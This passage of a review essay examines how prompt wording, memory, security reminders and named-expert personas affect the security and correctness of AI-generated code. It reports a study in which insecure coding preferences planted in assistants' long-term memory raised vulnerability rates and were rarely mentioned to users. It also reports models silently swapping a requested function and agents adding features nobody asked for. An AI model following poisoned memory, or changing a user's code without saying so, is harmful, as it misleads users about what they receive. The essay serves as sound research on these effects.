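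Among the database tasks, vulnerable options fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16 on the longer version of the email task but rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 on another. Majdinasab and colleagues did not repeat the 17 prompts, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the result for Petrov's name. The newer Copilot produced no vulnerable options on the longer email task without a famous name, so adding one could not have helped there.

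### Function names in a whole project

In June 2026, researchers posted an experiment on how the names already in a project affect coding agents, which are models that write and edit files over many steps. The job was to build an API (a set of functions that other programs can call) for managing documents, and then to extend it twice. The researchers added one of five prefixes (`secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` or `unsafe_`) to the names of the first four functions, or no prefix as a control. A fresh agent carried out each step. The instructions for the two extensions were identical in every condition, so those agents could see the prefix only in the code. The researchers ran each of the six conditions three times, for a total of 18 projects and 54 tasks.

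In all three `secure_` projects, the agent added password fields and hashed the passwords with bcrypt, although no instruction mentioned logging in. None of the other 15 projects had this feature. Agents in the `safe_` projects built their own system of error types, and those in the `energetic_` projects wrote more code that runs in the background. The prefixes also spread to new functions. For example, an agent that saw `secure_create_user` named a new function `secure_upload_document`. Most prefixes did not spread into new, separate parts of a project, but `energetic_` did in two of its three runs. The individual functions did not become more complex.

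If the researchers had named password hashing as their outcome in advance, a split of 3 of 3 against 0 of 15 would be strong evidence, with a probability of about 0.001 by chance. But they may well have noticed it afterwards. A project has many features, and one that appeared by chance in exactly three of the 18 projects would fall entirely within one condition about 1 time in 136, so someone who compared several hundred such features would expect to find a few of these patterns. This one fits the meaning of its prefix, which makes coincidence less likely, but a repeat with more runs and an outcome fixed in advance would settle whether the effect is real.

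Nobody asked for passwords, so even if the effect is real, the agents did a different job rather than the same job better, which is not quite an elicitation gap. Someone who wanted a simple document store would now have passwords to maintain and protect. In the mixture formula, the prefix may have changed the kind of project the agents took this to be, since software with function names that start with `secure_` usually has users who log in.

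Coding agents can take a prompt very literally and leave out basic protections when nothing hints at security. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and search, in 12 sessions. The prompts described the features but left the security settings open. According to Amplifying, which published the research, none of the 12 resulting applications limited how often a visitor could send requests, and nine accepted "a" as a password.

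The choice of web framework, the ready-made code an application builds on, affected scores more than the choice of agent. Both agents scored 92% to 96% with FastAPI and 73% to 75% with Next.js. About half of that gap came from protections built into FastAPI rather than from the agents' ability. The experiment did not vary any names, so it is only loosely comparable to the prefix result.

### Preferences stored in memory

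Assistants such as ChatGPT can store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations, when the user may have forgotten them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested the effect of unsafe stored preferences on 100 programming tasks in Python and 94 in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. For each task, they identified the pattern that would make the code vulnerable and told the assistant to remember that the user preferred it "for ease of debugging". They then gave the assistant the task in a new session.

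The average vulnerability rate rose for all four assistants tested (ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok) in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. Each stored preference names the unsafe pattern, so it is close to an instruction. The result therefore shows that assistants follow stored instructions, but it gives little evidence about whether they infer an author's skill. It also shows that the assistants could already write safer code for some of these tasks.

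The researchers also put the same sentence in the request and compared the two placements on the Python tasks. The warning columns below give the share of vulnerable programs that came with a warning about the risk.

| Where the preference was | ChatGPT: vulnerable | ChatGPT: warned | Gemini: vulnerable | Gemini: warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% | 13.9% |
| In memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 70.3% | 15.2% |
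| In the request | 61.3% | 67.4% | 62.0% | 57.5% |

ChatGPT and Gemini both wrote somewhat less vulnerable code, and were far more likely to warn the user, when the preference was in the request rather than in memory. With the preference in memory, ChatGPT mentioned it in 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%. The preference was worded identically in both places, so its position alone affected how the assistants used it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025, so current versions may behave differently.

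### Unclear wording or missing information

A vague request might lead to worse code because it sounds like a beginner, or because it leaves out facts the model needs. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 165 Python functions at four levels of clarity, from an expert engineer's precise specification to a novice's vague and sometimes contradictory wishes. None of the requests mentioned security. The researchers gave them to ten models and measured the vulnerability rate among the working programs by automatically comparing them with checklists written by experts.

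| Type of weakness | Clearest requests | Least clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| Injection, including SQL injection | 31.3% | 30.8% |

Access control and error handling depend on details such as who may do what, and the vaguest requests omitted or contradicted those details. But injection flaws did not rise steadily as the requests became less clear, and were rarest at the third of the four levels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a precise request can lead a model to the most direct solution, which is to paste input into a command.

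To test whether exact wording mattered, the researchers also rewrote each request twice at the same level of clarity, once with different vocabulary and once in a different order. The results barely changed. For the clearest requests, the access control rate was 13.6% with the original wording and 12.4% and 13.7% with the two rewrites. The models seem to have responded mostly to what the requests contained, although the rewrites could still have sounded like the same kind of person.

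These figures need some caution. Surprisingly, one of the smallest models wrote considerably safer code than Claude Sonnet 4. Only working programs counted, so the small model may have been scored mainly on simpler tasks, or the automated scoring may have been wrong. Wang and colleagues also had reviewers confirm that each request matched its level, but the paper describes its figures for reviewer agreement as placeholders.

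Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, separated wording from information more cleanly, although they measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. They studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a function's name and some examples of its results, then described the function in words so that a model could write it. Many students and teachers believed such prompts failed because beginners lack the right vocabulary.

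The researchers swapped terms in 953 of the prompts, for example replacing "integer" with "whole number" or the reverse, and had three models write 200 programs before and after each swap. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Some swaps in the other direction made them worse, mostly when the new word meant something else to a programmer. For example, all three models succeeded less often when a function was asked to "print" a result instead of "return" it, which is a different request.

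Missing information mattered much more. For 33 of the problems, Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts that a good description needed. For a function that adds up a grocery bill, one fact was that the total should have two decimal places. Students' last prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they contained every fact on the list and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. Students stopped as soon as a prompt worked, which may have raised both figures, but the pattern held when newer models received the same prompts. GPT-4o wrote correct code 86% of the time with complete prompts and 46% with incomplete ones.

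This comparison is weaker than the word-swapping experiment, because students who included every fact may also have written better prompts in other ways. The students' revisions still support its conclusion. Many students kept making small changes that led back to the same wrong result. Of the 44 attempts that escaped such a loop, 33 did so after the student added a missing fact or more detail, and only 7 after a trivial change of wording.

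## Does asking for secure code produce secure code?

In 2021, a comment asking Copilot to work "in a secure manner" did not make its database code any safer. Copilot was then little more than a text predictor. Experiments with newer models have given mixed results, even though these models are trained to follow instructions and should respond better to such requests. General reminders to write secure code usually changed little, while detailed instructions on how to avoid particular flaws sometimes helped a lot. Few researchers checked whether the safer programs still worked.

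Security reminders differ in how much they tell the model. "Write secure code" supplies no facts, while an instruction to follow the advice of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, refers to well-known standards without repeating them. "Avoid CWE-89" names a weakness, SQL injection, but not the remedy. "Send user input as a query parameter" supplies the remedy, so if the code then improves, that is weaker evidence that the model could have found the remedy without being told.

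### Five experiments

Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, gave 200 tasks to five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model solved every task in C, C++, Java and Python, for a total of 4,000 programs per prompting method. About half the tasks concerned known weaknesses, and others were ordinary exercises with strings or numbers. The researchers checked the programs with SonarQube, a static analysis tool, and two engineers reviewed some of its reports.

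An overlapping team (Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, 2026) then gave the same 200 tasks to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in C, Java and Python for *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*. They added 150 tasks from LLMSecEval, a benchmark of situations that tend to produce common weaknesses. They also used SonarQube, but counted the flaws it found rather than the programs that contained them.

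In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) used 424 riskier Python tasks. These include running system commands and handling untrusted files, and some explicitly call for an unsafe function. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the programs, and the researchers checked them with CodeQL and Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python. A very short prompt made a poor baseline because GPT-4o gave no usable code for 338 of the tasks, mostly because it refused. The researchers instead used a longer baseline prompt with rules on format and style. One rule told the model to choose safety and clarity over brevity when uncertain, so even the baseline slightly encouraged safe code.

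In 2025 the security company Backslash tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default*, the simplest prompts asked only for a particular application. The article doesn't report how many programs Backslash checked or how it checked them. The five percentages given for individual models are all multiples of 5, which is consistent with as few as 20 programs per prompt.

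The largest set of tasks comes from a poster by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*. They wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages, each with a risky version and a version with security guidance, and sampled each prompt five times from eight models. Static analysis tools checked the code, and experts, with help from GPT-5, made the final judgment. With the risky prompts, every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time.

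The starting rates are hard to compare across tests. Without a reminder, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable programs 4% of the time in the test of 2024 models, 76% in Urmi and colleagues' test and 90% in Backslash's. The table below shows how the rates changed as reminders became more specific. The first five rows give the share of vulnerable programs, and the last two give flaws per 100 programs.

| Test | No reminder | General reminder | Named standard | Detailed instructions |
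|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backslash, GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 35% | |
| Backslash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 0% | | |
| Urmi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 76.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% | |
| Urmi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 69.6% | |
| Kharma and colleagues, 2024 models | 4.0% | 4.4% | | 5.1% (list of weaknesses) |
| Kharma and colleagues, 2025 models, 200 tasks | 5.1 | 5.6 | | 2.2 (remedies) |
| Kharma and colleagues, 2025 models, LLMSecEval | 5.4 | 4.0 | | 0.3 (remedies) |

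### "Write secure code"

A general reminder barely changed the results in most of these tests. Among the 2024 models, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 161 to 175 out of 4,000. Among the 2025 models, the number of flaws on the 200 tasks rose from 92 to 100, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers wrote that the reminder increased the count for all three models, but in their data Claude's count fell slightly, from 46 to 43.

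The reminder seems to have helped on LLMSecEval, where flaws fell from 73 to 54. Nearly all of the drop came from Claude's Java programs, which went from 46 flaws to 28. Flaws in all the other programs combined went from 27 to 26. One model's results in one language can therefore look like a general effect.

Backslash's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception. The model wrote safe code 60% of the time with plain prompts and every time when told to "make sure you are writing secure code". If there were about 20 programs, eight unsafe ones would have become none, which is still a large change. It would also be a clear elicitation gap, because the added sentence contained no new facts. The same sentence raised GPT-4o's rate only from 10% to 20%, which might be just two more safe programs.

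An example from the test of 2024 models shows how a reminder can bring out unused knowledge without making the code fully safe. The task was to encrypt a message with a secret key. Here are GPT-4o's Python answers to the plain request and to the same request with "write a secure code" added, both shortened:

```python
# After the plain request
def encrypt_message(message, key):
    out = []
    for i, letter in enumerate(message):
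        out.append(chr(ord(letter) + ord(key[i % len(key)])))
    ...

# After the request with a reminder
def encrypt_message(message, secret_key):
    padded = pad_to_block(message.encode())
    cipher = Cipher(AES(secret_key), CBC(os.urandom(16)))
    encrypted = cipher.encryptor().update(padded)
    ...
```

The first function turns each letter into a number and adds the number of a letter from the key. Anyone who can guess part of the message can subtract it from the encrypted text to get part of the key. The second uses AES, a standard cipher, and starts from a fresh random value so that the same message looks different each time it is encrypted. GPT-4o's training had obviously covered AES when it wrote the first version.

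The second function still has a weakness, because its encryption mode, CBC, does not detect changes to the encrypted message. Cryptographers now prefer modes that do. The excerpt also ends before the function returns its result, so it does not show whether the program passes on the random value, which the recipient needs to decrypt the first 16 characters.

Kharma and colleagues do not report which of the two versions SonarQube flagged. A checker for misuse of encryption libraries would find nothing in the first function, which uses no library, but it might flag CBC in the second. It could therefore score the better program lower. The comparison also uses only one answer to each prompt, and another answer to the plain request might have used AES.

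### Naming a standard

In Backslash's test, GPT-4o wrote safe code 65% of the time when the prompt told it to follow OWASP's secure coding practices, compared with 20% after the general reminder. This fits the idea that a model draws on more specific knowledge when the request is more specific. The name "OWASP" doesn't explain how to fix any vulnerability, so GPT-4o must already have known some of the fixes.

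Urmi and colleagues tested the same idea with GPT-4o and found no benefit. One prompt named OWASP, CERT (another source of coding standards) and MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CWE catalogue. A second prompt asked for secure code without naming any of them. CodeQL or Bandit flagged 72.6% of the working files from the first prompt and 72.5% from the second.

The tasks may account for much of the difference. Backslash asked for applications and let the model choose how to build them. Many of Urmi and colleagues' tasks are inherently dangerous, and a program that has to run a system command will often contain something for a checker to flag, however carefully the model writes it. Weaknesses related to system commands made up 43.9% of the findings in GPT-4o's baseline programs and 49.7% after the strongest security prompt.

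The reminders did make the flaws less severe overall. As the prompts put more stress on security, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of the findings Bandit reported for GPT-4o, while low-severity ones rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Urmi and colleagues describe this as moving risk around rather than reducing it. That seems a little harsh, since a minor flaw is better than a serious one.

Bandit's rules may also hide some of the improvement. Bandit gives a low-severity warning about command injection when a program merely imports `subprocess`, Python's safer module for running commands. A model that replaces `os.system` with `subprocess` can therefore make the program safer while Bandit still flags the file.

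Llama's rate fell to 65.0% when the prompt warned that attackers might use the code, but the number of tasks for which it gave no usable code rose from 51 at baseline to 150. If Llama refused the most dangerous tasks, its rate could have fallen without it writing any safer code.

### Naming the weakness or giving the remedy

In the test of 2024 models, the most detailed prompt listed weaknesses relevant to the task and told the model to avoid them, write the code step by step and review it line by line. This prompt produced 203 vulnerable programs, compared with 161 for the plain request. The code was also about 19% longer. SonarQube found 1.8 flaws per thousand lines with the list and 1.6 without it, so the extra code may account for much of the increase. On the encryption task, GPT-4o did better with just the general reminder. After seeing the list, it used AES in ECB mode, which encrypts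 identical blocks of text identically, so patterns in the message remain visible.

Kharma and colleagues changed this approach for the 2025 models. They argued that long lists of weaknesses can overload a model and that a weakness's name seldom indicates what code to write. Their new prompt contained remedies for the type of task, general security rules and a checklist for the programming language. For encryption, the remedies could include a particular AES mode that detects tampering and a method for turning a password into a key.

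Flaws on the 200 tasks fell from 92 to 39, and those on LLMSecEval from 73 to 4. Flaws fell in all three languages, though proportionally least in C, which went from 52 to 31 on the 200 tasks, compared with 27 to 4 for Java and 13 to 4 for Python. Of the five experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a prompt can make code safer, provided the prompt contains the answer.

It is weaker evidence of an elicitation gap, since the prompt supplied the remedies. The remedies also make it harder to tell what helped in the earlier test, because the two teams tested different models. Giving the same models a list of weaknesses and a list of remedies would show whether the remedies made the difference.

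Ma and colleagues' large gains probably also come from detailed guidance. Vulnerability rates fell by 37% for the small model Qwen3-4B and by 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. In their example pair of prompts, both versions appear to ask for secure code, and the improved version also names specific Python risks such as command injection. If the other pairs are similar, the experiment compared detailed reminders with general ones, rather than with no reminder.

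Some of the improved prompts changed more than the reminder. They also specified where the program would run if the original request had left that out, and they reworded unsafe requirements, such as switching off certificate checks, to follow good practice. When models then wrote safer code, it was partly because the task itself was safer.

Ma and colleagues do not say whether 37% and 45% are relative reductions or percentage points, but relative reductions fit their other numbers better. The net gain was as low as 12 points for requests that conflict with security, so an average gain of 37 to 45 points across all three types of request would require drops of about 50 to 60 points in the other two, from starting rates of at most 66%. A 40% relative reduction from a starting rate of 60% would be 24 points, which is smaller but still substantial.

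They also warn that guidance can make safe code unsafe (a "regression"). In the conflicting requests, up to 19% of cases went from safe to vulnerable. This may be mostly chance. The vulnerability rate there was 52% before the guidance, and a 12-point improvement would lower it to 40%. If the answers to each request without and with guidance were independent random draws, 48% of the first would be safe, 40% of the second would be vulnerable, and 0.48 × 0.40, or 19%, would look like regressions.

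### Why the experiments disagree

The results depend heavily on the checker, because more careful code can set off more warnings. With the general reminder, the number of flaws in GPT-5's C programs rose from 17 to 23, but failures to check a server's security certificate fell from 7 to 2. Most of the increase elsewhere came from 7 new warnings about attempts to wipe secrets from memory. The programs overwrote the memory with an ordinary command, which a compiler, the software that turns C into an executable program, may remove as unnecessary. SonarQube flags this unreliable attempt but gives no such warning for a program that never tries to wipe the memory.

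Three more of the extra warnings concerned programs that check a file before opening it, which gives an attacker a chance to swap the file in between. The researchers regard both kinds as flaws in added protections, not signs of weaker security. Testing the code with exploits would avoid some of this problem.

A low starting rate also makes improvements harder to detect. The study of the 2024 models compared prompts separately for each model and language, with 200 programs per prompt. At a starting rate of 4%, about 8 of those programs are vulnerable. If a reminder cut that to 4, the drop would not be significant, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly four times in ten even if the reminder had no effect. The study found no significant reduction, but it could have missed a useful one. Pooling the models and languages gives a larger sample, but there the reminders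 seem to do slightly worse than the plain request, so a large hidden benefit is unlikely.

The effect of the general reminder did not depend on programming language in any simple way. Among the 2024 models, the reminder raised the number of flaws in Java from 59 to 92 and left C almost unchanged. Among the 2025 models, it lowered the number in Java from 27 to 22 and raised the number in C from 52 to 63. Language had a more predictable effect on how well detailed remedies worked. Many Java and Python flaws come from choosing the wrong settings, which a prompt can correct, but some C flaws depend on memory handling or the operating system, which makes a sentence of advice harder to apply.

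The two Kharma teams used the same 200 tasks and the same checker, SonarQube, so their results allow a rough comparison of the security of code from older and newer models. In the three languages that both teams studied, SonarQube found 5.1 flaws per 100 programs for both the 2024 and the 2025 models when prompts had no security reminder. Newer models may still make better use of detailed help. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) quotes work by Yan and colleagues that found this for hints about particular vulnerabilities. None of the five experiments covers models released in 2026, so they are a poor guide to the newest ones.

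All five also evaluated answers to single requests. A coding agent can run its program, read error messages and use a security scanner, which gives it more chances to find a flaw. But it also makes many decisions over a long task, and a security reminder at the start may have little influence on later ones. SecureAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark with realistic vulnerability scenarios for agents, found that a reminder did not raise the rate of solutions that were both correct and secure. Kharma and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that explicit security instructions are not reliable by themselves.

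### Does the code still work?

A reminder can lower the vulnerability rate by making a program do less, so the joint pass rate is the better measure. It is the product of two numbers:

```
joint pass rate = share that work × share of working programs that are safe
```

Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of programs work and half of those are safe, so 35% both work and are safe. A reminder to write secure code raises the safe share of working programs to 60%, but the extra checks break some programs and only 58% now work. About 35% still both work and are safe. A researcher who measured only security would report a clear improvement, even though users would be no more likely to get a safe, working program.

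None of the five experiments reports what share of programs passed functional tests. Urmi and colleagues came closest by inspecting the answers to 15 tasks by hand. All the programs addressed their task, but the models often replaced an unsafe function that the task explicitly required, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. GPT-4o did this in 3 of the 15 tasks at baseline and in 9 or 10 with the security prompts. Llama's count rose from 1 to 3 or 4.

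Someone who asked for `eval` only because it was familiar would probably welcome a safer substitute, but a program that relied on `eval`'s exact behaviour could stop working. The user might not notice the change, because the model was prompted to return only code and didn't mention that it had changed the function.

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Vero, Mündler and colleagues, tests both parts of the joint pass rate. Models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, and the researchers test whether each one works and then attack it. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs, so a model that got 60% of the tasks right would have a joint pass rate of about 30%. Models also did worse with less popular frameworks, which suggests that some failures come from missing knowledge that a general reminder could not supply.

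SecRepoBench, by Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues, measures the joint pass rate on C and C++ code from real projects. According to the passages that OpenSSF quotes, general and more specific reminders that also told the model to act as an expert did not consistently improve the rate. A prompt with a written security policy raised it by only 1.6 percentage points on average, far less than the gains from detailed guidance in the static analysis experiments. The gap could come partly from the harder code and partly from counting only programs that work.

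### Asking for improvements repeatedly

After a model writes code, the user can ask it to find problems in the code and then fix them. This is the method that Tony and colleagues preferred in their tests for *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2025). In the passages that OpenSSF quotes, they report up to a tenfold reduction in weaknesses relative to code length, even with two rounds. The review prompt doesn't mention specific weaknesses, so the gain suggests that models can often recognise flaws they did not avoid the first time.

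More rounds of revision can make code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, began with ten C and Java programs that tools and experts had checked for flaws. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, with no person correcting the code between rounds. In separate series, they asked for better security, more features, greater speed or an unspecified improvement.

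| Request in every round | New vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |
| Make the code better | 67 | 14 |
| Improve speed or memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |

Requests for security did the least damage, but they still led to 38 new vulnerabilities across 100 versions of code that had started out safe. GPT-4o replaced standard encryption functions with its own, used outdated methods and added layers of protection that did not fit together properly. Only 27% of the security rounds left the code safer overall, and most of those were among the first three rounds.

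The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in the last three. These averages imply far more than the 387 separate vulnerabilities that Shukla and colleagues counted, so they presumably include the same flaw in every round it survives. Longer and more complicated code also tended to have more vulnerabilities. The researchers recommend having a person review the code between rounds and letting the model run at most three rounds by itself.

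The two results can be reconciled. Tony and colleagues measured the improvement in new code, which often contains obvious mistakes. Shukla and colleagues started with code that had already passed a security review, so the model had little to fix and many ways to introduce errors. It also had ten rounds in which to introduce them, rather than two. A good test would start with ordinary model-written code, continue for ten rounds and measure the joint pass rate after each one.

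### What the guidance recommends

OpenSSF published a guide in August 2025 for people who write standing instructions for coding assistants. It recommends instructions that are short, specific and relevant to the project. Its sample text starts with a request for secure code but consists mostly of concrete measures, such as parameterising database queries, keeping passwords out of the code and using well-known libraries for encryption. The guide tells users to copy only the relevant parts of this very long sample, because irrelevant instructions may lead a model to write unnecessary or even incorrect code to defend against attacks that could not happen.

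The guide suggests asking the model to review its first answer, find problems and then improve it, which is close to Tony and colleagues' method. The guide also suggests having the model "run or simulate" security tools and revise the code until it passes. A real scan gives the model new information about the program, while a simulated scan is only the model's guess about what a tool would report.

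OpenSSF's guide doesn't generally recommend telling the model that it is an expert, since some experiments found that this did not help or made the code worse. The guide does suggest referring to standards, including OWASP's Top 10 list of web application risks and its more detailed verification standard. These documents set out what a secure application needs, but they don't show that a model will write one when a prompt mentions them. Tony and colleagues found that simple prompts naming established standards could do about as well as more complicated methods, which supports the advice, but Urmi and colleagues' later result with GPT-4o counts against it.

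According to the guide, its advice draws on expert opinion and recommendations in the literature, and it encourages readers to experiment. It does not report a test of its own sample text. The closest available test is the later experiment with remedies on the 2025 models, which supports OpenSSF's preference for specific instructions over general ones. But that experiment did not measure whether the programs worked, so it cannot show whether users would get more programs that are both correct and secure.

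## Does asking for a named expert's style produce better code?

In the small trials so far, asking for a named expert's style changed comments, variable names and tests more clearly than it changed a program's design or whether it worked. Unlike a security reminder, a prompt such as "code like Kent Beck" doesn't state its aim and relies on what the model has learned about that person. Programmers like these prompts because a name is shorter than a list of the person's habits.

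### One task, written as John Carmack and as Donald Knuth

Anaconda, a company that distributes Python software, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that plays Wordle, a game in which the player has six tries to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks a letter green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and gray if the word doesn't contain it. The prompts were nearly identical apart from their openings. One began "You are John Carmack, a legendary game programmer", and another named the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Carmack is famous for the fast code in games such as Doom, and Knuth for *The Art of Computer Programming*, a long and rigorous work on algorithms.

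Part of the program removes words that the clues have ruled out. Here are the two versions, shortened and with some names changed:

```python
# As John Carmack
def submit(self, clues, guess):
    green = {i for i, c in enumerate(clues) if c == "Green"}
    yellow = {i for i, c in enumerate(clues) if c == "Yellow"}
    found = {guess[i] for i in green | yellow}
    gray = {guess[i] for i, c in enumerate(clues)
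            if c == "Gray" and guess[i] not in found}
    self.words = {w for w in self.words
                  if all(w[i] == guess[i] for i in green)
                  and all(w[i] != guess[i] and guess[i] in w for i in yellow)
                  and not any(letter in gray for letter in w)}

# As Donald Knuth
def submit(self, clues, guess):
    kept = []
    for word in self.words:
        if self.is_consistent(word, guess, clues):
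            kept.append(word)
    self.words = kept

def is_consistent(self, word, guess, clues):
    # Check green clues first
    for i, clue in enumerate(clues):
        if clue == "Green" and word[i] != guess[i]:
            return False
    # Letters that the green clues do not account for
    remaining = [word[i] for i, c in enumerate(clues) if c != "Green"]
    # Check yellow clues
    for i, clue in enumerate(clues):
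        if clue == "Yellow":
            if word[i] == guess[i] or guess[i] not in remaining:
                return False
            remaining.remove(guess[i])
    # Check gray clues
    for i, clue in enumerate(clues):
        if clue == "Gray" and guess[i] in remaining:
            return False
    return True
```

The Carmack version packs the whole test into one expression, has no comments and uses sets, which Python can search quickly. The Knuth version moves the test into its own function, checks one rule at a time and explains each step.

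The two versions also give different results when a guess repeats a letter. Suppose the answer is ABIDE and the player guesses SPEED. The first E comes back yellow and the second gray, because the answer has only one E. The Knuth version keeps track of how many of each letter a word has left, so it rules out ELDER, which has two Es. The Carmack version ignores a gray letter if the same letter is yellow or green elsewhere in the guess, so it keeps ELDER. This difference fits the two men's reputations, but the trial produced only one program for each name, so it could easily be luck.

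Anaconda ran each program on 500 simulated games. Four of the programs came from prompts that named no one. Another prompt, the "hybrid", combined Carmack, Knuth and the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson. The results have separate rows for "Linus" and "Torvalds", apparently two programs in the style of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

| Name in the prompt | Games won | Time per guess |
|---|---|---|
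| None, program 1 | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| None, program 2 | 63.0% | 2.8 ms |
| None, program 3 | 84.6% | 4.2 ms |
| None, program 4 | 85.8% | 2.0 ms |
| Katherine Johnson | 86.8% | 1.7 ms |
| Hybrid | 85.4% | 2.6 ms |
| John Carmack | 85.0% | 2.1 ms |
| Donald Knuth | 82.8% | 2.5 ms |
| Guido van Rossum, creator of Python | 61.8% | 4.3 ms |
| Martin Fowler, author on software design | 48.6% | 2.6 ms |
| "Linus" | 48.2% | 1.4 ms |
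| "Torvalds" | 0% | 5.1 ms |

The table does not support Anaconda's conclusion that the right persona can make the difference between mediocre and exceptional code. The four programs from prompts without a named expert won between 0% and 85.8% of their games, and the two from Torvalds prompts won between 0% and 48.2%, so the same kind of prompt can produce very different programs. On average, programs from prompts without a name won 58% of their games, and those from prompts with one won 62%. Johnson's program, the winner, won only five more games out of 500 than the best program from a prompt without a name. Playing 500 games measures one program precisely, but it doesn't show how well another program from the same prompt would play.

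The strategies overlapped too. The Knuth program and the fourth program written without a named expert both scored possible guesses by how common their letters were and where in the word they appeared. Claude could evidently find that approach without Knuth's name in the prompt.

### "Code like Kent Beck"

Kent Beck is famous for test-driven development, the practice of writing a small test before the code that has to pass it. Someone told him that a coding assistant worked better after they added "like Kent Beck would" to the prompt. In *Taming the Genie* (January 2026), Beck described how he tried to check this.

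He chose a rope, a way of storing very long text so that edits are quick. Normally, deleting a character from the middle of a text means moving every character after it. A rope leaves the original text unchanged and records the new text as the part before the deleted character followed by the part after it. That takes three small objects, two for the parts and one to join them, however long the text is.

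Beck first added only "code like Kent Beck" to the prompt. The variable names improved, and one long test script became separate tests of individual behaviours, as Beck would write them. The architecture did not change. The model still built the rope as an ordinary binary tree in a single class, whereas Beck uses the Composite pattern, a standard design in which a single piece and a combination of pieces offer the same operations, so other code can treat them alike.

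He then told the model to do what he would do, which was to use the Composite pattern and divide behaviour among small, specialised classes. The model wrote separate classes for a substring and a concatenation. Beck thought the result was even simpler than his usual version, which has an extra class for empty text and another that wraps an ordinary string. The model used a substring covering the whole text instead of the wrapper class.

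To separate the two effects, he compared four groups:

| Prompt | Names and tests | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary | One class |
| "Kent Beck" only | Better names, separate unit tests | One class |
| Design constraint only | No reported improvement | Small classes in the Composite pattern |
| Both | Better names, separate unit tests | Small classes in the Composite pattern |

The four-group design is good because it shows what each part of the prompt does alone. But Beck used only one task, and he judged the code himself, knowing what he hoped to see. He described the results in words rather than scores, so it is hard to tell how consistent they were. He also wrote the design constraint after seeing the name fail to change the architecture, so it targeted the feature he later judged.

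Early in Beck's comparison, the control programs were so long that they hit the output limit, which cut them off and caused syntax errors. Beck noticed and raised the limit. Otherwise, he would have credited the use of his name in the prompt with fixing errors that the limit had caused.

The prompt named the Composite pattern without explaining it, so the model must already have known how to write one. Neither the plain request nor Beck's name got it to use the pattern. This is an elicitation gap only if the Composite version is better, and Beck's preference for it is partly a matter of taste.

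Beck doubts that describing his style to a model is the best way to get better code. He would rather have many agents add the same feature to a project, each tidying the code first to a different degree, and select the agents that succeed at the lowest cost. This would measure good style by its effect on later work, without requiring agents to imitate a particular programmer.

### What a famous name stands for in the training data

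A reader who commented on Beck's post objected that "like Kent Beck" is vague. Beck has written a lot, and the model cannot tell which parts matter for the task. Much of what it learned about him also came from other people, who quoted him, argued with him or misunderstood him. The reader expected the prompt to produce an average of what the internet says about Beck, so he preferred to have the model collect recommendations from Beck's own writing, then check the list himself and point the model to it.

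This objection fits the mixture formula. A name shifts the model toward text that usually appears near that name, and for most famous programmers that text is likely to be articles and discussions about them, with relatively little code they signed. This could also explain Beck's results. Articles about him discuss testing and clear names at length, and both improved, but they probably say less about how he would implement a rope.

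Models' tendency to write typical code may be a bigger problem than poor imitation of an expert. In April 2026 Beck wrote that coding assistants produce "a degraded facsimile of the mediocre code" they trained on. If he is right, naming an expert would have to change a model's usual output a great deal to get expert-level code.

Tests of named personas often measure how convincing the imitation is. Implicit Labs' *All personas* includes a Kent Beck persona that got full marks on eight questions, such as whether to write tests before or after the code. The scores measured accuracy, authenticity and how much the answers differed from the model's answers without the persona. All eight questions asked for advice, so a persona could get full marks without writing any code.

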